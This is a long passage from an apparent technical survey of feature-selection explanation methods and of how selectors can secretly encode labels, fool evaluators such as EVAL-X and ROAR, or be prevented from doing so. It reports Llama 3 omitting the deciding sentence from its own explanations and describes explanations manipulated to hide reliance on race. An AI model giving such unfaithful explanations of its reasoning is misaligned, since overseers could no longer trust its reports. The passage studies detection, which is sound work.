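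The evaluator can also be wrong. It is trained on random masks that show each pixel with probability one half, so about 392 of the 784 pixels are visible, and almost never fewer than 340. A mask with one visible pixel is far outside this training, which may explain part of L2X's drop in accuracy on the digits. Puli and colleagues give a more extreme case in which an evaluator wrongly associates one noise feature with a label of 1 and another with a label of 0. A selector with access to the label can then show the matching noise feature and get a perfect score.

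### Explanations made from the label alone

Hsia and colleagues tried to get good EVAL-X scores without using anything about the classifier except its predicted label. They counted how often each word occurs in positive and negative film reviews. For a review that the classifier labelled negative, they selected the words in it most typical of negative reviews.

The classifier was right 92.5% of the time. Hsia and colleagues counted a selection as detected if the evaluator's accuracy was more than 10% lower than the classifier's. With one word per review, the evaluator was right 61.5% of the time. With 10 words, it was right 83.7% of the time, so the selection was no longer detected. Its accuracy rose to 89.4% with 20 words and 92.4% with 100. Reviews in this dataset average 728 words.

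Someone with access to the evaluator can search the review for a single word that makes the evaluator output the desired label. Hsia and colleagues, working without access, trained four imitations of the evaluator and used their votes to choose words. The real evaluator was right 91.0% of the time when given 100 words chosen this way.

The selected words contain evidence for the label, which is what EVAL-X is meant to measure. But a good score is not evidence that the classifier used those words. The selection also depends on a label predicted from the whole review, so it can encode that prediction even when every selected word looks relevant.

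### Weak and strong detection

Puli and colleagues call a test a weak detector of encoding if no selection that encodes gets the best possible score. They call it a strong detector if every selection that doesn't encode scores higher than every selection that does.

EVAL-X is a weak detector. Its highest possible score is that of the full input, and any other selection falls short of it by

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid x_S)\big)\Big].$$

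This gap is zero only if the selected values give the same label probabilities as the full input. Nothing else about the input, including the selector's choice, can then add information about the label, so a selection with the best possible score can't encode.

The proof assumes that the selector can reach the best score. In the three-bit example, this takes two bits, c and the bit that c points to. If the selector may show only one bit, the best score it can reach is −0.44, and the dishonest selection achieves it. Such limits are common because people want short explanations.

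A penalty for each open gate can have the same effect. With a penalty of 0.1, the honest pair of bits scores −0.33 − 0.20 = −0.53, slightly higher than the dishonest single bit, which scores −0.44 − 0.10 = −0.54. With a penalty of 0.2, the totals are −0.73 and −0.64, so the dishonest selection scores higher. REAL-X trains its selector to maximise an EVAL-X-style score with such a penalty, so it also risks favouring dishonest selections.

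EVAL-X is not a strong detector because it scores the dishonest selection above both constant ones. ROAR is not even a weak detector, because it gives the dishonest selection the best possible score.

### Measuring the encoded information

ENCODE-METER, also by Puli and colleagues, measures encoding directly. Let $E_S$ be 1 if the selector picks exactly the set $S$ for an input and 0 if it doesn't. ENCODE-METER is the average information that $E_S$ and the label carry about each other once the selected values are known:

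$$\phi=\mathbb{E}\big[I(E_S;\,y\mid x_S)\big].$$

The measure is zero exactly when the selection doesn't encode. In the three-bit example, someone who sees only that a is 1 knows only that the selector has a 50% chance of showing a, since c is equally likely to be 0 or 1. That chance rises to 64% if they learn that the label is 1 and falls to 17% if they learn that it is 0. On average, learning the label provides 0.10 nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms, about whether the selector would show a.

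STRIPE-X subtracts a multiple of this amount from the EVAL-X score:

$$\text{STRIPE-X}=\text{EVAL-X}-\alpha\,\phi.$$

A selection that doesn't encode always scores at least as well as a prediction made with no features. For two equally common labels, that prediction scores −0.69, so a lower score indicates encoding. With α set to 20, as in all of Puli and colleagues' experiments, the dishonest selection in the example scores −0.44 − 2.04 = −2.48.

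For any encoding selection and any non-encoding one, a large enough α ranks them correctly. But the required α grows as the amount of encoding shrinks, so no single value works for every selector. A large α also magnifies errors in the estimate of $\phi$. With α at 20, overestimating $\phi$ by 0.005 nats would push the score of the honest selection that always shows a below −0.69.

One way to estimate $\phi$ is to train a classifier to predict, from the selected values with and without the label, whether the selector would choose that set of features. If the label changes the prediction, the selection encodes. The labels come from the EVAL-X evaluator. Another way is to generate complete inputs that match the selected values and a given label, and run the selector on them. This requires a good generative model but avoids training a new classifier for each selector.

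Puli and colleagues tested the scores on images made of four patches. The two on the left showed colours, and the two on the right each showed a cat or a dog. If the top colour was blue, the upper animal determined the label, and if it was red, the lower one did. The table uses the retrained model's loss as the ROAR score, and higher is better in every column.

| Selection | Encodes? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
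|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top colour and the animal it points to | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower animal | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| One of the two colour patches, depending on the label | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| The patch that best supports the predicted label | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Only the animal that the colour points to | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

STRIPE-X put all three encoding selections below −0.69 and both honest ones above it. But it succeeded only narrowly on the last row, and a selector that encodes less could have passed as honest. That row's scores imply an estimate of 0.023 nats for $\phi$, while the true value is about 0.22 if both colours and both animals are equally common.

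### A language model that leaves out the switch

Puli and colleagues also used STRIPE-X on explanations by Llama 3, a language model from 2024. They generated 10,000 short reviews, each with one adjective describing the reviewer's day and one describing the film. A second sentence either left the adjectives as they were or told the reader to swap them. Llama 3 had to give the sentiment about the film and select the words that explained it.

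The test covered the five most common selections, which accounted for 8,136 reviews. The EVAL-X score was −0.497, well above −0.69, so it did not clearly indicate a problem. ENCODE-METER was 0.114, and the resulting STRIPE-X score was −2.78. In more than 70% of the reviews, Llama 3 selected the adjective that described the film but not the sentence that determined which adjective did so.

The prompt told the model to include every word it had looked at and to select as few words as possible. These instructions conflict when the swap matters, so the result may partly reflect the prompt. The reviews were designed to contain a switch, so the experiment doesn't show how often such omissions occur in ordinary text.

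### Explanations that depend on the class

A selector with gates normally reads only the input, but many other explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME, score features for one class at a time. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, call these methods class-dependent and show that they can leak the label when used to explain the true class.

In the three-bit example, such a method could show whichever of a and b equals the true label. At least one of them does in 95% of cases, so the evaluator would be right at least 95% of the time, while the full input allows only 90% accuracy. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath give a medical example in which a patient has a 55% chance of returning to hospital. If the explanation omits "denies" from a note that the patient denies chest pain, the chance may appear to be 80%.

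Class-independent methods, which never receive the true label, provably can't beat the full input on average when the score is the log-probability of that label. A method that explains the predicted class instead of the true one is class-independent, but it can still make the predicted class look too likely for a particular patient by leaving out evidence against it.

The experiments used heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital discharge summaries. For each input, an evaluator trained on random masks received a growing share of the top-ranked features. Seven class-dependent methods were used to explain the true class, and for many of them the evaluator scored better with some of the features than with all the features.

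SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL instead rank features by how well they preserve the probabilities of all classes. Their scores generally stayed at or below the full-input score, but slightly exceeded it on two datasets. Leakage can't explain those excesses, so they give a rough measure of the evaluator's error. The class-dependent methods exceeded the full-input score by more, which supports leakage as the main cause of those larger excesses.

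The ranking was less clear when the class-dependent methods explained the predicted class. The table shows the best average score over all shares of features, where higher is better. REAL-X is in the same group as SHAP-KL.

| Data | Best method that considers all classes | Best method for the predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| Heart recordings | REAL-X, −0.068 | Grad-CAM, −0.069 |
| Retinal photographs | FastSHAP-KL, −1.400 | Integrated gradients, −1.443 |
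| Discharge summaries | SHAP-KL, −0.618 | LIME and SHAP-S, −0.614 |

### Checks from 2025 and 2026

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* tests the predictor with an attack. A second selector, the attacker, searches each text for words that make the predictor output the wrong label. If the predictor treats a full stop as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can select a full stop from a negative one. The paper proves that a flexible enough attacker can always find such a pattern if the predictor relies on one. However, a successful attack does not prove that there is a code, because a mixed review also contains genuine evidence for the other label.

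The same paper shows how easily a predictor learns from meaningless selections. A selector that was not rewarded for accurate predictions kept 10% of each beer review. A predictor trained on these snippets was about 95% accurate on the training data, while one trained on full reviews was about 58% accurate on the same snippets. The first predictor did much worse on new reviews, so it had probably memorised many of the snippets. Accuracy on training data is therefore a poor test of a selection. The 58% may understate what the snippets contain, because the second predictor had never trained on snippets.

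Other recent tests look for deliberate deception, which is a different problem from encoding. AXE, from *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025), scores rankings of features without a correct ranking for comparison. In one experiment, models relied on a protected attribute, such as a person's race, but their explanations were manipulated to point to a harmless feature. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) reports that AXE detects this manipulation with a 100% success rate.

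*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) adds a control for the test itself. It scores explanations made of curves that show how a model's output changes with each feature. Before comparing methods, it shuffles the values along each curve or replaces the curve with noise, and checks that the score falls. If a scrambled explanation still scored well, the score would not depend on the explanation's content.

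A similar control could work for masks. Each patient would keep their own mask, but the selected values would come from another patient. If the predictor stayed accurate, its accuracy would have to come from the mask. This test would detect the selector that shows height for pneumonia and hair colour for a cold. It would miss the dishonest selector in the three-bit example, because shuffling the shown bits reduces accuracy to 50%, just as it would for an honest selection.

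## How can selection be kept from carrying hidden information?

A selector can pass a hidden code only if it receives the whole input and the predictor learns what its choices mean. REAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues proposed together with EVAL-X, trains its predictor only on random masks, so the predictor never learns the code. SUWR, a method from 2024, gives the selector only values that it has already passed on to the predictor. Hide&Seek, from 2026, still trains the selector and predictor together but mixes random values into the features to make closed gates harder for the predictor to detect.

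### REAL-X: a predictor trained on random masks

In joint training, the selector and the predictor share one objective. REAL-X gives the predictor its own:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(r\odot x),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Each entry of the mask $r$ is a fair coin flip that has nothing to do with the input. The selector keeps the usual objective, but can change only its own parameters:

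$$\min_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{m\sim q_\beta(m\mid x)}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(m\odot x),\,y\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_0\Big].$$

Each training step masks every example twice, once at random to update the predictor and once with the selector's gates to update the selector. The selector's update uses REBAR gradients. Fully training the predictor before training the selector works about as well.

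A selector could encode the diagnosis by showing a patient's height for pneumonia and hair colour for a cold. REAL-X trains its predictor on heights from patients with either illness in their usual proportions, so the predictor gives the overall frequency of pneumonia whatever the height. The code therefore doesn't improve the predictions, and the selector has to choose informative values instead.

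On the three benchmark datasets with a hidden switch, REAL-X selected the switch feature $x_{11}$ for every example, while no jointly trained method selected it for more than 61.5% of examples. REAL-X also found more of the important features than INVASE, but a larger share of its selections were wrong.

| Functions in the dataset | Important features found, REAL-X | Important features found, INVASE | Wrong among selected, REAL-X | Wrong among selected, INVASE |
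|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 98.4% | 80.6% | 10.7% | 1.3% |
| A and C | 96.7% | 80.4% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| B and C | 93.5% | 86.3% | 2.6% | 1.1% |

Jethani and colleagues attribute the wrong selections to the requirement that the predictor work with random masks. The penalties may also have contributed. The researchers chose λ separately for each method to maximise accuracy, and REAL-X's λ was between a quarter and a half of INVASE's, so REAL-X was penalised less for each extra feature.

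On the digit images, REAL-X's own predictor was right 93.8% of the time and the EVAL-X evaluator 86.7%, compared with 56.9% for the best jointly trained method. The seven-point drop from predictor to evaluator can't come from a code that the predictor learned. A likely cause is that the selector trains against one particular network and tends to pick pixels that suit that network's errors, which the evaluator doesn't share.

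This comparison favours REAL-X, because EVAL-X trains its evaluator the same way REAL-X trains its predictor. Jethani and colleagues ran two further checks. For the benchmark with 11 features, they trained 2,048 separate networks, one for each possible set of features, and gave each selection to the matching network. REAL-X still came first on all three datasets, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.798 on the first, compared with 0.773 for the next best method.

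The second check used chest X-rays. For each of 50 images, two radiologists saw the selections of four methods in random order and ranked them by whether they gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, ahead of BASE-X (2.29), INVASE (2.85) and L2X (3.57). Its selections tended to follow the margins of the heart, which doctors measure for this diagnosis. Radiologists can't read a code they have never trained on, so the ranking is good evidence that the selected regions are informative in themselves, but weaker evidence about what the model relied on.

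### The burden of predicting from every subset

REAL-X's predictor has to approximate $p(y\mid x_S)$ for every set $S$, including those the selector will never choose. There are 2,048 possible sets for 11 features and about $10^{236}$ for an image of 784 pixels. Comparing the single evaluator with the 2,048 separate networks gives a rough idea of the error for 11 features. The single evaluator's area under the curve was 0.001 to 0.027 lower, and the ranking of the methods hardly changed.

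As with EVAL-X, the random masks resemble the selector's less as the number of features grows. With 11 features, 11% of random masks have at most three open gates, so the predictor still trains on some small selections. With 100 features, a mask with at most five open gates comes up less than once in $10^{22}$ draws, so the predictor has to extrapolate to the small selections the selector makes.

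Ellinson and colleagues suspect that this mismatch explains REAL-X's weaker predictions in their experiments. Its accuracy was highest when it kept most features and fell quickly as λ rose. They also added 89 irrelevant features to the benchmark. On the simplest problem, where only $x_1$ and $x_2$ matter, REAL-X then scored an F1 of 48 for finding the right features, compared with 90 for their own method. INVASE scored 100 with the ideal λ but 0 with the λ that ordinary tuning would have chosen.

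Choosing a value to stand in for a closed gate is also difficult. If zero means "missing", a value of exactly 0 calls for a different prediction from a value of 0.001, so the ideal predictor has jumps that a neural network can't easily reproduce. Jethani and colleagues recommend a stand-in outside the feature's range, but Senetaire and colleagues note that the REAL-X experiments used zero. They also tested constants from −10 to 9 on one benchmark dataset. Both the selections and the predictions became much worse outside the range from −1 to 1, so the recommended option did badly in that test.

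### Does REAL-X avoid leakage?

Ellinson and colleagues list REAL-X among the methods that avoid information leakage, but their judgement is about its predictor. Oosterhuis and colleagues looked at its selections and concluded that it does leak, because its error on their ten-bit problem was lower than is possible without leakage.

REAL-X can beat the limit even with a predictor that has learned no code. Suppose the input is a pair of bits and the label is 1 only if both are 1. A single 0 then determines the label. A selector that reads both bits can show just one 0 whenever there is one, and both bits otherwise. This takes 1.25 bits on average and allows perfect predictions, even from a predictor trained on random masks. A selector whose choice doesn't depend on hidden values needs at least 1.5 bits on average for perfect predictions, because it can't choose the first bit based on which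 one is 0.

The selector in this example has feature leakage. If it shows the first 0 it finds, selecting only the second bit reveals that the first bit is 1. But the visible 0 alone determines the label, so the choice of bit adds no information about the label, and the selection doesn't encode under the definition of Puli and colleagues. Some of REAL-X's advantage on the ten bits, which form five such pairs, may come from this harmless kind of leakage. The experiment proves that REAL-X's selections depend on hidden values, but not that they mislead anyone about the label.

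REAL-X's selections can mislead in the noisy three-bit example, where c determines whether the label usually follows a or b. For any λ between about 0.12 and 0.25, REAL-X's objective favours showing only the bit that c points to over showing both c and that bit, or showing nothing. The predictor assigns the correct 70% probability to the label matching the visible bit, so it hasn't decoded anything from the selection. But a reader who sees only a cannot tell that c determined whether a was relevant.

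Hsia and colleagues used word lists to choose words based on little more than the predicted label, and those words still scored well with an evaluator trained on random masks, which suggests the same weakness. REAL-X uses an evaluator of this kind to train its selector, so its training can reward such choices too.

Selection can carry hidden information even when it always includes the switch. In experiments by Oosterhuis and colleagues, REAL-X also selected $x_{11}$ in every case on the first benchmark dataset with a switch, yet it went below the limit on the ten bits. So separate training keeps the predictor from learning the selector's code, but the selector can still use hidden values to decide what to show.

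### SUWR: revealing features one step at a time

Oosterhuis and colleagues prevent this by withholding the hidden values from the selector. Their method, sequential unmasking without reversion (SUWR), starts with every gate closed and builds the selection as follows.

1. The selector receives the values revealed so far and outputs a probability of stopping.
2. A coin flip with that probability decides whether to stop. If it does, the predictor makes its prediction from the revealed values.
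3. Otherwise, the selector outputs probabilities for the remaining features, and the program draws one or more of them and opens their gates.
4. The process returns to the first step, up to a maximum number of steps. An open gate never closes again.

The selector starts without any of a patient's values, so its first choice follows the same probabilities for every patient. Suppose it always reveals the temperature first. For the patient with a temperature of 39.2 °C, it reveals the heart rate next because of the fever, then stops based on both values. The mask is (1, 0, 1), and the selector produced it without using the cough value.

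The reason this works in general is that every set of features revealed along the way is part of the final selection. Write $g$ for the probability of continuing and $s$ for the probability of revealing a particular feature next. If the selector reveals one feature per step, it can reach temperature and heart rate, $t$ and $h$, in two orders, so the probability of selecting exactly these two is

$$\big[g(\varnothing)\,s(t\mid\varnothing)\,g(x_t)\,s(h\mid x_t)+g(\varnothing)\,s(h\mid\varnothing)\,g(x_h)\,s(t\mid x_h)\big]\,\big[1-g(x_t,x_h)\big].$$

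This expression does not include the cough's value, so two patients with the same temperature and heart rate have the same chance of this selection, which is the condition for no leakage. The rule against closing a gate again is essential because the selector could otherwise read the cough's value, use it to decide whether to reveal the heart rate, and then hide the cough.

This protection doesn't depend on how the networks are trained. Oosterhuis and colleagues train the selector and predictor together, because the predictor has no hidden information to decode. They use the score-function estimator for the choice of features and an ordinary gradient for the stopping probability. The ordinary gradient is possible because each sampled sequence runs to the maximum length and the loss weights every possible stopping point by its probability.

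### What honest selection costs

If every combination of feature values can occur, a selector without leakage cannot avoid the blind first step, even though it seems wasteful. Suppose a selector must choose exactly one feature. Its chance of choosing the temperature may depend only on the temperature, its chance of choosing the cough only on the cough, and so on, and these chances must add up to one for every patient. If a higher temperature raised the chance of choosing the temperature, no other chance could fall to compensate. The same holds for every feature, so all the chances must be constant.

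In the three-bit example, a single bit chosen without leaking information therefore allows only 70% accuracy, compared with 90% for the jointly trained pair that leaves out c. SUWR can reach 90% with two bits by revealing c first and then the bit it points to. On the ten-bit problem, a step-by-step selector that doesn't leak information can reveal one bit of each pair, then reveal the other only if the first is 1. This takes an average of 7.5 features for perfect predictions, while TabNet needed only two because it leaked information.

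The restriction also rules out some harmless choices, such as showing whichever bit of a pair is 0. A feature that the selector has checked stays in the selection even if it turns out to be irrelevant for that patient. The explanation therefore lists every value the system checked, which may include values that didn't matter.

Oosterhuis and colleagues conjecture that SUWR can reproduce every leakage-free selector if all combinations of values can occur, but they have no complete proof. Without that condition, the claim can fail. Suppose a form has three boxes and exactly one is always ticked. A selector that shows only the ticked box has no leakage, because the tick already implies that the other boxes are empty. SUWR can't reliably do the same, because the first box it selects may be empty, and it then has to keep that box in the selection.

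### How SUWR performs

On the ten bits, SUWR was the only method that stayed within the range possible without leakage, and it came close to the limit. The next test used the benchmark with separate training and test data. The table shows the area under the ROC curve for all three datasets with a switch, and the selections for the first of them. In the last row, the predictor receives exactly the features that generated each label.

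| Method | Switch selected | Important features found | Wrong among selected | Area under the curve, three datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 56.5% | 79.2% | 34.7% | 0.781, 0.788, 0.876 |
| INVASE | 56% | 91% | 10.2% | 0.792, 0.780, 0.877 |
| TabNet | 99.7% | 91.5% | 29.5% | 0.789, 0.791, 0.870 |
| REAL-X | 100% | 99.9% | 41.9% | 0.748, 0.774, 0.842 |
| SUWR | 100% | 98.0% | 20.0% | 0.810, 0.816, 0.896 |
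| Correct features | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.818, 0.823, 0.902 |

SUWR was at least as accurate as the other methods here and came within about 0.01 of the best available result. Oosterhuis and colleagues think leakage gives a model more ways to overfit, because a code that works on the training data may fail on new data.

However, SUWR had an advantage over INVASE and REAL-X. It was limited to five steps with one feature per step, and five is the largest number of features that matter in these datasets. The other two methods had no such limit. Half the examples in the first dataset have only three important features, so if a method always selected five, including all the right ones, 20% of its selections would be wrong. SUWR's error rate was exactly 20%, which suggests that it rarely stopped early. But Oosterhuis and colleagues report that its results on a simpler problem were robust to the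 choice of limit.

REAL-X's error rate on this dataset was 10.7% for Jethani and colleagues, 15% for Ellinson and colleagues and 41.9% here. The first and last studies used the same λ, so other details of training must matter a good deal.

On images of digits and clothing, SUWR was more accurate than REAL-X at every number of selected pixels or patches. It also beat the concrete autoencoder, which selects one set of features for all images, although the lead on digits was marginal above 30 pixels. On clothing, SUWR was more accurate with six nine-pixel patches than the concrete autoencoder was with ten. SUWR approached the accuracy of a network that received the whole image while using a fraction of the features.

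The order of the steps can also explain a prediction. In one image of a 3, the first three patches left only 3 and 8 as plausible answers. The fourth patch was blank, which favoured 3. When the researchers filled this patch with grey pixels, the prediction changed to 8. A plain mask would have marked the blank patch as selected without showing that its blankness decided between the two digits.

The selector must run once per step, up to 50 times for a digit image, whereas INVASE and REAL-X need only one run. Revealing whole patches reduces the number of steps but makes the explanation coarser.

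### Filling closed gates with plausible values

In both REAL-X and SUWR, the predictor receives information about which gates are closed. Senetaire and colleagues train the selector and predictor together but hide the gaps by replacing unselected features with random values drawn to fit the selected ones, a technique called multiple imputation. If the draws are realistic, the predictor's input looks like a complete record.

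One test of filling in unselected pixels with random draws from a fitted distribution used pictures that join a handwritten digit and an item of clothing in random order, with the digit as the label. Any selected pixel in the clothing half is a mistake. With about 10% of the pixels selected, random draws led to fewer such mistakes than filling with zeros, whether the predictor was trained jointly with the selector or on random masks. In photographs of smiling and unsmiling faces, random draws did only about as well as filling with a constant. The approach needs a model that can produce realistic values for any set of missing features, which can be hard to build.

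### Hide&Seek: mixing instead of removing

Hide&Seek avoids this difficulty by drawing a replacement value for each feature separately, in practice from another randomly chosen patient. Its soft gates mix these values with the patient's own. Backpropagation can train the selector and predictor together, without randomly sampling the gates. After training, features with a gate above 0.5 count as selected.

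Increasing the penalty gradually was crucial. Hide&Seek found 98% of the important features on average across six benchmark datasets when λ grew as the square of the training time, 78% when it grew linearly, and only 38% when it grew as the square root.

On the three datasets with a switch feature, $x_{11}$, Hide&Seek selected the switch at a median rate of 100%, compared with about 51% for INVASE. When Ellinson and colleagues gave every pair of features the same correlation, at values from 0 to 0.9, Hide&Seek's rate stayed above 99%. If the predictor had learned to detect and exploit the replaced values, the selector should have started to omit the switch.

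The results were less even on the records of 30,000 credit-card clients. Ellinson and colleagues kept the real features, many of them highly correlated, but generated the labels with the benchmark's rules so that the correct selection was known. They used the client's age as the switch. The table shows median F1 scores over 20 runs.

| Rule for the label | Hide&Seek | INVASE | REAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
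| A | 99 | 100 | 86 |
| B | 67 | 100 | 59 |
| C | 100 | 99 | 69 |
| A or B, depending on age | 74 | 57 | 62 |
| A or C, depending on age | 81 | 74 | 66 |
| B or C, depending on age | 71 | 62 | 52 |

Hide&Seek did best wherever there was a switch, but under rule B it scored 67 against INVASE's 100. It found 67% of the important features, and 26% of the features it selected were wrong. Rule B appears to use four consecutive monthly bills, and bills from neighbouring months are similar, so one can partly substitute for the next. Hide&Seek still predicted the labels better than INVASE (area under the curve 0.885 against 0.863). Its predictor may also have used features that the explanation leaves out because their gates, though partly open, were below the 0.5 cut-off.

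### How far does Hide&Seek's guarantee reach?

Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage is impossible if the predictor's input $z$ has the same distribution as the original data, because the predictor then can't distinguish replaced values from real ones. They prove that this holds for hard gates if the replacements come from the distribution of the hidden features given the selected values:

$$p(z)=p(x_S)\,p(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S)=p(x),$$

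where $\bar S$ is the set of unselected features. Hide&Seek itself uses soft gates and draws each feature separately, so the proof doesn't cover it.

Soft gates change the distribution even for independent features. If a feature and its replacement both follow a standard normal distribution, a gate of $m$ gives the mixture a variance of $m^2+(1-m)^2$. This is 1 for a gate of 0 or 1, but 0.82 for a gate of 0.9 and 0.5 for a half-open gate. A single value near zero is therefore only weak evidence that a gate is partly open, but from the sizes of 11 values together, a predictor could distinguish all gates being half open from all gates being closed about 79% of the time.

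With a yes-or-no feature such as the cough, the mixture can also reveal the gate's value, since gates of 0.1 and 0.2 produce different mixtures whenever the patient and the randomly drawn patient differ on that feature. A selector could therefore encode hidden information in the exact gate value. The benchmark doesn't test for this because all its features are normally distributed.

When features depend on one another, the predictor can spot replacements that were drawn separately. If a record holds the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, for example, a replacement for one will almost never match the other. Ellinson and colleagues reply that the predictor would first have to learn how the features normally fit together, which is much harder than recognising a zero. Their results with correlated features support this. They also tried knockoffs, artificial features built to preserve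 the correlations, but using them identified fewer important features than separate draws on one benchmark dataset (89% instead of 98%) and no more on the others.

The proof also treats the selected set as fixed, although the selector chooses it from the data. Ellinson and colleagues acknowledge this problem for knockoffs, but it also affects their main argument. Suppose c is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the selector opens its gate only when c is 0. When c is 1, a fair coin flip replaces it, which is a correct draw if the bits are independent. The predictor then receives a 1 only a quarter of the time instead of half. It can receive a 1 only when c is hidden, so a 1 always means that c is 1. The selector's choice therefore carries information even with hard gates and perfect replacements.

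Random replacement does remove the advantage of this code. In the three-bit example, if a special symbol marked the closed gate, hiding c whenever it is 1 would open half a gate fewer on average without reducing accuracy. With the coin flip, the best possible score falls from −0.33 to −0.45. Opening fewer gates makes up for this only if λ exceeds 0.25, and with a penalty that large, opening none is better still. This may be why Hide&Seek found the switch so reliably despite the gaps in the proof.

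Hide&Seek also has no guarantee against leakage by the standard that Oosterhuis and colleagues apply to REAL-X, because its selector receives every feature and its mask may depend on any of them. Even with hard gates and correct draws, a selector limited to one bit would score −0.51 by showing the bit that c points to and −0.61 by always showing a, so it would again do better by hiding the switch from the reader. Ellinson and colleagues measured how often the selected features were the right ones, but didn't compare Hide&Seek's error with the limit for selectors without leakage. A user can still test a trained selector by changing values that it left out and checking whether the mask changes.

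## What do gates show about a network that is already trained?

A hospital that already uses a pneumonia model may want to know what that model relies on. Training then has to leave the model frozen and change only the gates, or the selector that computes them. The training target is usually the model's own output instead of the true diagnosis, so the explanation has to cover the model's mistakes too. A selector could still open different gates for different diagnoses, but the frozen model can't learn to use the pattern of open gates as a code for the diagnosis.

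When the model is frozen, the weak point is the masked input, because the model has usually trained only on complete records. Training the gates means searching many masked records for one that gives the right output. Suppose the hospital's model predicts "pneumonia" when every value is zero, a record no patient ever had. For a patient with pneumonia, the search could then settle on a mask that removes every value, and the explanation would be that the model used none of the patient's data.

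### DiffMask: the same output from fewer words

DiffMask, the 2020 method of De Cao and colleagues, looks for the smallest part of a text that keeps a frozen network's output nearly the same:

$$\min_{\beta,\,b}\;\sum_x \lVert m\rVert_0\quad\text{subject to}\quad D\big[f(x)\,\|\,f(\hat x)\big]\le\epsilon\ \text{ for every } x,\qquad \hat x_i=m_i x_i+(1-m_i)\,b.$$

Here $f$ is the frozen network, $\beta$ the selector's parameters, $D$ a divergence such as Kullback–Leibler (KL), and $\epsilon$ the largest change in the output that the user accepts. Gradient descent can't enforce this limit directly, so training minimises $\lVert m\rVert_0+\lambda(D-\epsilon)$ and adjusts $\lambda$ as it runs. $\lambda$ grows while the change exceeds the limit, which puts more weight on preserving the output, and shrinks once the change is within it, which puts more weight on closing gates. The user therefore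 sets $\epsilon$ instead of searching for a good $\lambda$.

The gates are hard concrete, so some of them are exactly zero during training. A word's score in the finished explanation is the probability that its gate is nonzero, because any nonzero gate lets information through.

The vector $b$ replaces every word whose gate is closed. Training sets $b$ together with the gates, which helps with the problem of unfamiliar inputs because a vector that disrupts the network's output would violate the limit. But a vector that preserves outputs need not be neutral. If $b$ acted like a mildly positive word, closing more gates would push a film review towards "positive", and the selector could influence the result through the number of gates it closed. Using the same $b$ for every text limits this effect but does not rule it out.

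Masking 46.3% of the input tokens to a BERT model that rates the sentiment of sentences changed its F1 score from 37.9% to 38.3%. The masks preserved the model's performance, but this does not show that the model reached its answers in the same way.

### Hindsight bias

An explanation can preserve a network's output and still misrepresent how the network produced it. De Cao and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that receives a sequence of digits and two query digits, such as 8 and 1. The network predicts whether the sequence contains more 8s than 1s, and it is right more than 99% of the time.

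The sequence 8, 3, 1, 8, 5 has more 8s than 1s, so the answer is yes. Masking everything except a single 8 also gives yes, because one 8 is more than no 1s. Exact search for the smallest sufficient set therefore keeps one 8 and discards the rest. But the network can't have ignored the other digits, since it had to count both 8s and 1s to be right so consistently. De Cao and colleagues call this error hindsight bias. A digit can look dispensable once the answer is known, even though the network had to process it to reach that answer.

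DiffMask counters the bias by restricting the selector's inputs. It uses the same small classifiers for every sequence, and they compute the gates only from the frozen network's hidden states up to a chosen layer. A digit's gate closes if any classifier outputs a closed gate for it. At the first layer, the hidden states contain nothing about the query, so DiffMask keeps all the digits. At the next layer, they reflect the query but not yet the counts, so DiffMask drops the 3 and the 5 and gives the 8s and the 1 equal scores.

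The researchers also scored the hidden states. The network was small enough for them to work out the correct scores, which are equal for the states of all the 8s and 1s and zero for the rest. The table shows the average Jensen–Shannon divergence from those scores, where 0 is a perfect match and 0.69 is the maximum.

| Method | Divergence from the correct scores |
|---|---|
| Exact search | 0.27 |
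| Integrated gradients | 0.27 |
| Noise-based method of Guan and colleagues | 0.24 |
| Information-bottleneck attribution | 0.18 |
| DiffMask | 0.00 |

The task suits DiffMask because one layer of this network only separates the relevant digits from the others. Real networks have no such layer to use as a reference. For a question about where the Broncos practised before the Super Bowl, exact search kept little more than the answer, while DiffMask also kept the question, the verb "practice" and the other places named in the passage. DiffMask kept one wrong candidate, a hotel, until layers 13 to 16 of the 24-layer network.

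DiffMask gives a more believable account of how the network found the answer, but that account depends on the classifiers. If the hidden states show that a word is irrelevant but a small classifier can't detect this, DiffMask keeps the word. When De Cao and colleagues removed the classifiers and trained separate gates for each text, the results again resembled those of exact search. This suggests that DiffMask reduces hindsight bias mainly by restricting the selector, since the objective alone does little to prevent it.

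### From words to connections

Gates can also close parts of the network instead of parts of the input. In *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (2023), Chintam, Beloch and colleagues adapted DiffMask to the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, and trained one mask for all sentences. Closing a head's gate replaced its output with the same head's output for a contrasting sentence, such as one about a man instead of a nurse. Five of the ten highest-scoring heads also appeared in the results of two other methods.

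A list of heads doesn't show how they work together. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, therefore put the gates on the connections. In a transformer, each attention head and each feed-forward block adds its output to a running total, and later components read that total. A component's input is thus a sum of earlier outputs, and Edge Pruning gives every term of the sum its own gate:

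$$\text{input}_i=\sum_{j\text{ before }i}\big[m_{ji}\,y_j+(1-m_{ji})\,\tilde y_j\big].$$

Here $y_j$ is the output of component $j$ for the real prompt, and $\tilde y_j$ is its output for a corrupted prompt with a different correct answer. The connections that stay open form a circuit, a small part of the network meant to account for its behaviour on one task.

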